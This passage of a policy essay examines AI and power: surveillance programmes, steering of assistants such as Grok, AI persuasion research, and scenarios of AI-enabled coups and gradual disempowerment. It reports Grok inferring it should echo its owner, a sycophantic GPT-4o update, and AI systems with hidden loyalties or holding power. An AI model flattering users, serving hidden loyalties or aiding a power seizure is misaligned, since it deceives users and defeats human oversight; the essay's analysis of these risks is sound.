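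AI could weaken such a requirement before it takes effect. The current rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a name, email address or other identifier. Just Security points out that an analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could find an American whose name nobody entered. A model could also identify an American whose name an agency had removed from a report, without the formal request analysts normally have to make.

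A member of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, wrote both Just Security articles. They describe what models could do rather than what agencies have done. The public cannot check what agencies have done, because any court decision on AI in this programme is still classified. An agency could also use software to improve oversight, for example by recording every question analysts ask a model and blocking some of them.

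Restoring Section 702 with strict limits would not affect SOMALGET or similar programmes, because they operate under Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to collect data in bulk abroad without naming a target or getting court approval.

### Joining the government's own databases

The government holds tax returns, benefit claims and health records. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops a federal agency from giving someone's records to another agency without that person's consent. But it makes an exception for "routine use", which an agency can define for itself by publishing a notice.

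In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records and to seek access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. Agencies had reported about $162 billion in improper payments the previous fiscal year, so they had good reason to compare records.

In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it wanted to deport. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. One federal judge refused to block the arrangement in May, but another halted it in November.

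In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps the agency select people for deportation, track departures and manage cases. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows officers a map of possible targets, a file on each person and a score for how likely the person's address is to be correct. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department.

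Palantir says its customers control their own data and denies building one database of all Americans. That may be true, but an officer who can search ten databases at once can learn much the same as from a single merged database.

### Germany and Xinjiang

Police in the German state of Hesse use Palantir's software to search their databases. In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing this kind of analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were too broad. It reasoned that combining records can reveal things about a person that no single record does, so the police may need a stronger reason to combine records than to keep them. American law mostly regulates how the government obtains records and puts far fewer limits on how it uses them afterwards.

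European rules on purchased data are weaker. *Governance of Data Purchases by European Intelligence Agencies*, from interface, calls for stronger regulation and oversight of intelligence agencies that buy advertising data. It also warns that foreign adversaries can get the same data.

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that the app prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to detention camps.

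The platform shows how surveillance can lead to mass detention when courts do not prevent it. It also shows that a government still needs many people to act on what its computers find. The region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in roughly a year while it was expanding the system.

### When the system picks the wrong person

Merged data can contain mistakes that nobody notices until an official acts on them. In October 2025, Texas checked its more than 18 million registered voters against SAVE, a federal citizenship database that had recently gained Social Security records. The check flagged 2,724 people as possible non-citizens, but officials in Travis County found that about a quarter of those flagged there had already proved their citizenship. The errors were few compared with the number of voters, but common enough that a flag alone was a poor reason to remove anyone from the rolls.

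By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many face-recognition programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The best programs have improved since then, but photos taken in the street are often worse than those used in tests. 404 Media reported that ICE's face-recognition app gave two different wrong names for the same woman during an immigration operation in Oregon.

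Language models can make errors that are hard to detect. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. An analyst may act even on a doubtful answer, because missing a real threat could bring more blame than investigating an innocent person. It is also difficult to measure how often a model correctly predicts an attack. If a person it flags never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or the person may have changed their mind.

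### Whether people censor themselves

Surveillance can affect people whom no agency ever investigates. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass surveillance. Visits fell by nearly 30 percent. Reading the articles was legal, so the fall suggests that some people avoided them out of fear. However, the study was not an experiment, so interest in these subjects may have changed for other reasons.

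In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff asked Americans whether they would comment online on a news story about air strikes. People she had reminded of government surveillance were less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. A study of what people say they would post can't show how long the effect lasts in ordinary life.

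In China, Martin Beraja and three other economists compared police purchases of face-recognition technology with records of local unrest and found that police bought more of it after protests. Places with more of the technology then saw fewer protests in conditions that usually encourage them, such as good weather. Fear may have kept some people at home, and police may have stopped others before they could gather. None of these three studies tested language models that can read private messages, so the effect of that kind of surveillance remains unknown.

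### The agencies' case

Officials say Section 702 is one of their most valuable sources. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the government says more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. In November, officials warned that a delay in restoring the law would put lives at risk.

That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it does not show that the FBI needs to search those messages for Americans without a warrant. The warrant amendment that failed in 2024 also made exceptions for emergencies, consent and known signs of a cyberattack. The reforms that Congress passed that year give officials a stronger reply. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the amendment but said in 2026 that about 56 reforms had made "a huge difference" (quoted in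 Holland & Knight, 2026).

Agencies also point to oversight by the surveillance court. ODNI reports that the court refused one request under Section 702 in February 2025 and approved a new certification on drug trafficking that April. The court can therefore refuse requests, although it hears mainly from the government.

The case for letting the government buy data rests partly on foreign competition. The Spokesman-Review reports that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available data about adversaries. But according to an ODNI report described by CBS News, foreign governments can also exploit commercial data. If the danger is that China can buy Americans' location records, banning their sale would protect Americans better than letting the FBI buy the records.

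AI-specific safeguards are weaker. In June 2026, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but gives no details. Some protection now comes from contracts. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by an OpenAI insider, describes the company's understanding that the Pentagon will not use its models for domestic mass surveillance, including through purchased data. The public cannot check whether the Pentagon honors that understanding.

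### Is the AI race responsible?

Most of these programmes have origins other than AI competition. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces major changes in how agencies share information to the attacks of 2001. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, long before the current AI competition. Palantir was already working for ICE in 2014. The sharing of tax records served deportation policy. China's government justified its system in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and local unrest led Chinese police to buy face recognition. These governments would probably have wanted such tools even without a race to build the best AI.

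Rivalry between states gives governments a reason not to restrict data collection. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that American control of internet traffic gives the country "panoptic power", an ability to watch others that they can't match. A government that values this ability has less reason to limit what its companies collect. Rivalry also helps explain why the Pentagon wants frontier models on its secret networks, where it can use them on data it already has.

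Commercial competition has a more direct effect because it makes using AI to read personal data cheaper. DeepSeek and Google cut prices to win ordinary customers, but a police force can pay the same price. At $0.018 per million tokens, police in a city of one million people could use AI to read a year of residents' words for about $85,000, less than the cost of employing one detective.

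## Who shapes what people learn from AI

Informational power can also come from shaping what people learn. When a voter asks an AI assistant which candidate supports a new railway, the assistant usually gives one answer and leaves out most of the pages that a search would have listed. Both the company that runs the assistant and governments can influence that answer.

Few people rely on assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in a year, but only 1 percent of people called them their main source. Use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Press Gazette reports no growth in Britain or the United States. Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026) reports that 8 percent of Americans told the Pew Research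 Center in October 2026 that they used chatbots for election information. AI answers reach many more people through search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) notes that Google puts AI summaries above its ordinary results and does not let users opt out.

### Where someone can change an answer

| Point of control | What changes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
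| Training data | The text a model first learns from | Developers, and anyone who publishes a great deal of text |
| Later training | The kinds of answers a model tends to give | Developers, sometimes under government rules |
| Hidden instructions | What a model should mention or avoid | The company that runs the assistant |
| Choice of sources | The web pages a model reads before it answers | The assistant's or search engine's owner |
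| Ranking | Which sources and answers come first | The assistant's or search engine's owner |
| Advertising | Which paid messages users see | Advertisers and the company that sells the space |

New hidden instructions can take effect within minutes. Changes to the training data usually have to wait for the next model.

### Training data

A government can influence a model without any contact with its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages matching about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of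 the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would still leave most of the copies in the training text.

The researchers also gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other articles from state-controlled media had a weaker effect.

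The researchers looked for the same influence in a commercial model by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, later found the same pattern in current models.

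The comparisons between languages have a weakness, because people who write in Chinese may be more positive about China even without state direction. The experiment with Llama 2 avoids that problem, but it used a small model and may not reflect how companies train their models.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that government-controlled outlets produced 39 percent of the state and public media pages in English web data in 2013, and 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect training text. The figures depend on the classification of broadcasters such as Voice of America. Under an earlier classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. State and public media made up 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur. A government can therefore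 have much more influence over a model's training data in a language with little other text online.

Developers can filter propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views. Other researchers can dispute this choice because the paper explains it, but they cannot scrutinize filtering that a developer keeps secret.

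### Later training

After pre-training, developers train a model further to give the answers they prefer, but this training can have effects they did not intend. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up ratings when training the model. Before it was withdrawn, the update changed how ChatGPT answered a huge number of people.

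China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard called for developers to test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. Because the second group included questions about China's political system and history, developers could not comply by making a model refuse every political question.

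Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Other developers' models have also learned from Chinese state media, so DeepSeek's later training may explain part of the difference. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of later training from that of different training data.

The United States has a much narrower rule. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models, and the order does not cover models sold to the public. But the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government is taking a side in a political dispute while asking for neutrality. A developer that wants federal contracts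 might also change its public models, because maintaining two versions costs more.

### Grok's hidden instructions

Companies can give an assistant a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before a user's question. The best-documented attempts to steer political answers this way involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's instructions included an order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI co-founder who blamed an employee for making the change without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and IT-Online reports that the company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

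Musk complained in June that Grok was repeating the views of the established media, and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025). Within days, Grok had praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

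The New York Times tested Grok with several of these prompts, using 41 political questions from a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mainly about social issues (FlowingData, 2025). Prompts are therefore a quick but imprecise way to steer a model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so xAI's instructions probably caused much of the slant.

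Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its owner, and the company told it to form its own view. This behaviour can increase Musk's influence even if nobody ordered it.

Outsiders could discover and test several of these changes because they could see the prompts, but published prompts may be incomplete. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions they could not read.

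### Sources, ranking and advertising

Researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests its searches strongly affected its recommendations.

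OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the developer interface and demanded a choice, which ChatGPT normally refuses to make. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts could get the consumer apps to make similar recommendations. Voters can also get a recommendation by explaining what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically against a Republican in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Because this answer followed the voter's stated aim, it is harder to call biased than a recommendation to someone who has expressed no preference.

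State media can influence an answer at this stage too. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues had models read a country's state media before answering, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language state media, which governments mostly write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

An assistant's owner can also change which sources the assistant cites most, and users may not notice. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI services by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Overall, the services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October they cited social media less, and cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often. A voter who asked the same question in September and October could have received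 answers based on quite different sources.

One developer's choices can also affect a competitor's answers. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Grokipedia's account of an abortion law in Ohio introduces the governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four AI models rated the neutrality of articles about members of governments, and Grok rated Grokipedia's articles as biased.

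There is much less evidence about advertising. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. There is no well-documented case of an advertiser paying to change an assistant's political answers. A company might still avoid offending its advertisers, as newspapers sometimes have, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because every user gets a different answer.

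### How far a conversation changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They compared these participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

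A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, roughly 40 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to participants' views and personal details added less than half a point on average, so microtargeting mattered less than many people fear. Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to use a lot of facts and evidence.

With that instruction, only 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 16 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

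These results give only limited support to the fear that the largest companies will have uniquely persuasive models. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political campaign could do this without a frontier developer's resources.

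The largest companies have a clearer advantage in audience size. Suppose a campaign persuades 100,000 people to talk to its chatbot and shifts each person's views by 10 points, a total of 1 million points. An assistant with 100 million users would have ten times that total effect if it shifted each user's views by a tenth of a point. Such a small change would also be much harder to notice.

Two follow-ups extend these findings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines behaviour as well as opinions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. The conditions in this research still differ from ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, whose conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to argue about politics with an assistant for that long,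 and most assistants are not instructed to persuade them.

### How accurate the answers are

An assistant can mislead people without trying to persuade them. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, in a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC and described in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 percent of all answers and 76 percent of Gemini's had at least one significant problem. These problems include missing and misleading attributions, so the answers were not necessarily false. Major accuracy problems affected 20 percent of all answers. The broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, so they have an interest in the result.

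The study that Gardner describes used questions with clearer right answers. It covered 63 close American races and collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The services gave no usable answer to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

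In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports concerns that chatbots could affect how people vote, both by making mistakes about voting and by recommending candidates.

Other tests found higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates as high as 48 percent. Answer length can explain large differences between tests. If a model gets each fact right 98 percent of the time, a guide with 30 facts has about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one error.

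Assistants do better when asked whether a rumour is true. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, but AI summaries in search engines failed more often than those results. All the questions were in English, so the findings may not hold in languages where state media supply more of the text.

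### Who pays for reporting

AI assistants that summarise the news depend on publishers to report it. Publishers earn money from advertisements and subscriptions when people visit their sites, but a reader who gets the answer from a summary may never visit. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a study of almost 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time.

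Searches with summaries produced about 40 percent fewer visits, even counting both kinds of click. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short text can answer, and people might have clicked less after asking those anyway.

A local newspaper with revenue of $2 million and costs of $1.9 million makes a profit of $100,000. If half its readers come from Google, AI summaries appear on half of their searches, and the summaries cut visits from those searches by 40 percent, the newspaper loses 10 percent of its readers. If revenue falls by the same proportion, the profit becomes a loss of $100,000. The newspaper might have to lay off a reporter or two, although subscription income could soften the loss.

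Large publishers can cope better because they spread the cost of an investigation over more readers and can sell their articles to AI companies. The press reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A small newspaper has little bargaining power on its own because AI companies don't need any one newspaper's articles. Yet local and regional news supplied 17 percent of the citations in Gardner's election study, compared with 10.8 percent for national news. AI services may therefore weaken some of the sources they use most.

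Many publishers block the programs that collect their articles, but this leaves more of the remaining training text to governments that give theirs away. A publisher that blocks an assistant may also lose the few readers the assistant would have sent. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 percent, or nearly half of those users, said they often or always clicked through to the original source. Pew's figure for summaries is much lower, which suggests that people may exaggerate how often they click, though summaries and chatbots are different products.

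### Steering, bias and sameness

A company steers an assistant deliberately if someone changes it to influence what users believe. Proving this requires evidence of what people intended as well as what the assistant said. For Grok in July 2025, the evidence includes a public complaint from its owner, a published instruction, and a test of its answers before and after the change. The Convovo study alone would not prove that SpaceXAI wanted Grok to favour Republicans or that OpenAI wanted its model to favour Democrats.

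Researchers need a standard to measure unplanned bias against. They can check answers about voting deadlines against the actual dates, but a fair share of Republican recommendations is much harder to define. It could mean recommending Republicans in half the races, recommending them in the share of races they are likely to win, or making no recommendations at all. Researchers can also change one part of the training data and measure the effect, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

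Even accurate and fair AI answers can be a problem if they are too similar. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them use ideas from an AI model. Readers generally rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more similar to each other. Political arguments could also become more alike if millions of people learn them from the same few models.

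The Convovo results show why researchers need to compare models as well as users. Grok and GPT chose the same candidate in less than 10 percent of races, so the advice usually depended on which of the two a person used. But GPT recommended the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so people who used only GPT would have heard nearly the same partisan advice everywhere. To show that this makes people think alike, researchers would have to track users' opinions over time and compare them with those of people who rarely use assistants.

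### Is this control?

Most people get news from several sources, which is the best reason to doubt that AI companies control public opinion. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54 percent of people used social media and video networks for news, 52 percent used television, and 51 percent used news websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Someone who hears a false claim from an AI assistant may soon hear it corrected elsewhere. A correction is less likely when the claim is about a school-board election that no local newspaper covers, or when the other sources also rely on AI summaries.

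Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. But people can use an assistant more than once. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated change survives until the next. The total just after each conversation approaches a limit, x:

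x = 10 + 0.4x

x = 16.7

Just before the next conversation, 6.7 points would remain. This estimate is probably too high, because a second conversation about the same issue may persuade less than the first. Even so, repeated conversations can sustain an effect that fades after each one.

Assistants can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But a later paper, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, found that AI can also increase belief in conspiracies. Users benefit from AI's ability to persuade only if the company that runs the assistant uses it well.

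Media ownership was concentrated long before AI. Three companies publish about 90 percent of Britain's national newspapers by circulation, and for more than a century a few rich owners have influenced politics through their newspapers and, later, television channels. Economists estimated that Fox News increased the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that received the channel between 1996 and 2000. AI assistants from several new companies could make the media more diverse than it is now.

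A newspaper's owner has to work through editors and reporters, who can object, resign or tell a competitor. At xAI, one employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone. A newspaper's readers also all see the same article, so critics can quote it and rival papers can answer it. An AI assistant's answers are private and vary from one person to the next. To find a small slant, researchers have to ask hundreds of questions, and the company can change the assistant's instructions before they publish.

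## From market power to lasting political power

If an AI company overcharges or slants its answers, customers can leave, journalists can expose it and legislators can change the law. Some researchers fear that AI could weaken all these remedies at once. This could lead to what Rose Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, calls extreme power concentration, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Today, by contrast, even Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, has to obey the law wherever it operates.

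Hadshar describes three routes to that future. A small group could use AI in place of human staff to seize institutions, grow so rich that institutions no longer constrain it, or stop the public from understanding and responding to what is happening. The experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most. She worries mainly about combinations.

### Seizing institutions without human staff

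People who want to overthrow a government need others to help them or at least stand aside. In 1967, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and the rest of the army let them. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where plotters must expect officers, officials and ordinary soldiers to refuse to go along.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could control the systems instead of persuading people. The paper's main concerns are systems that obey one person rather than the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to much better AI than everyone else.

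This route depends on several demanding conditions. AI must be able to do most of the work of seizing power, and governments must use it for that work. A small group must control the systems, and everyone else must fail to discover the plan in time and lack the means to stop it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, but fielding one such weapon is much less than automating an army.

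The best objection is that powerful people check one another. Generals, judges, legislators and rival companies would all lose from a coup, so they have good reason to test military AI and to keep humans in important posts. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on an AI system that could have its own goals.

These checks should work well while several groups have similar AI. They would be weaker if one developer were far ahead, because the inspectors' tools might not find what the developer had hidden. A war, or the fear of one, could also push an army to deploy AI before anyone had tested it properly.

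### Why rulers have needed workers

About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. The owners of AI could use wealth to gain lasting political power only if AI first took over much of this work, so that the money went to them instead of to workers. They would then have to keep their lead over competitors, and governments would have to fail to tax or restrain them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people who lose their wages could also lose political influence. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This need has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it limits even dictators, who have to keep their own police and soldiers loyal. If AI replaced people in these roles, a government could ignore its citizens with much less harm to itself.

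This could happen without anyone planning it, as companies replace staff to keep up with competitors and armies automate to keep up with foreign armies. In the worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems hold the power and no humans are in charge. Hadshar is concerned with cases where a few people remain in control. In both scenarios, ordinary people have lost their bargaining power.

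Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the intelligence curse, and their essay series of that name compares AI with oil. Rentier states live mainly on income from a natural resource, so they gain little from educating workers they don't need. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in those two countries, the curse would be taking hold.

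But oil states have differed greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 per person a year, and each country had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

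Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions were the cause.

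Norway is also an imperfect model for AI, because neither it nor any other democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work. Oil gave Norway's government extra income, but Norwegians still staffed the civil service, the army and most of the economy.

### Has income moved from workers to owners?

AI has not yet clearly shifted income from labour to capital. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American GDP has been around 60 percent for more than a century, but the US government's measure of its share in private business outside farming fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016, years before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of very large firms, among other causes, so a new fall would not prove that AI was responsible.

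AI companies' sales also suggest that the effect is still small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, or 0.14 percent of the world's wages. Even if every dollar spent on its models replaced five dollars of wages, workers would lose only about 0.7 percent of their income, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. If it did so again, it would equal 1.6 percent of the world's wages, and at the same five-to-one ratio it would replace about 8 percent of them.

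Forecasts of when AI might replace most workers vary by decades. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the answers are a poor guide to timing.

### Who would get the money?

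Even if AI replaces a great deal of labour, cheap access to it could keep developers from becoming overwhelmingly rich. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the world's paid work, for which employers now pay $10 trillion a year. A monopolist that charged half the old wages would earn $5 trillion a year. If competition cut the price to a twentieth of the old wages, all developers would earn a total of $500 billion, and the businesses buying AI would save $9.5 trillion. Those businesses would pass part of the saving on to consumers as they competed with each other.

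Cheap AI is therefore a good defence against one developer becoming richer than governments. However, it does not restore the wages of workers whom AI replaced. They could buy cheaper goods but would still have less to bargain with.

A lead may also be too short to matter. In Hadshar's most extreme version of this route, a country or company outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of world GDP uses AI to grow by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The table shows its share of world GDP by how long this advantage lasts.

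| Length of the lead | Leader's share of world GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 4 months | 26.5% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 25 years | 99% |

To outgrow the world at this rate, a leader would have to stop its methods from spreading for decades, give up some gains from trade, and prevent its own factions from trying the same thing against one another. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader's economy doubled every year, it would reach 99 percent of world output in under nine years, so the outcome depends heavily on how much AI speeds up growth. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, also argues that the first AGI project's chances of dominating the world depend on the speed, scale and concentration of progress.

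Governments have also subdued very powerful companies. In the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company ruled much of India with an army of about 260,000, larger than Britain's own. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown. This came only after a century of company rule, and the Indians whom the company had governed still had no vote. The company fell partly because it depended on soldiers who could turn against it, a weakness that a company with an AI workforce might not have.

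### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse. Jedlička expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. That conflict could delay AI, redirect it or reverse its spread.

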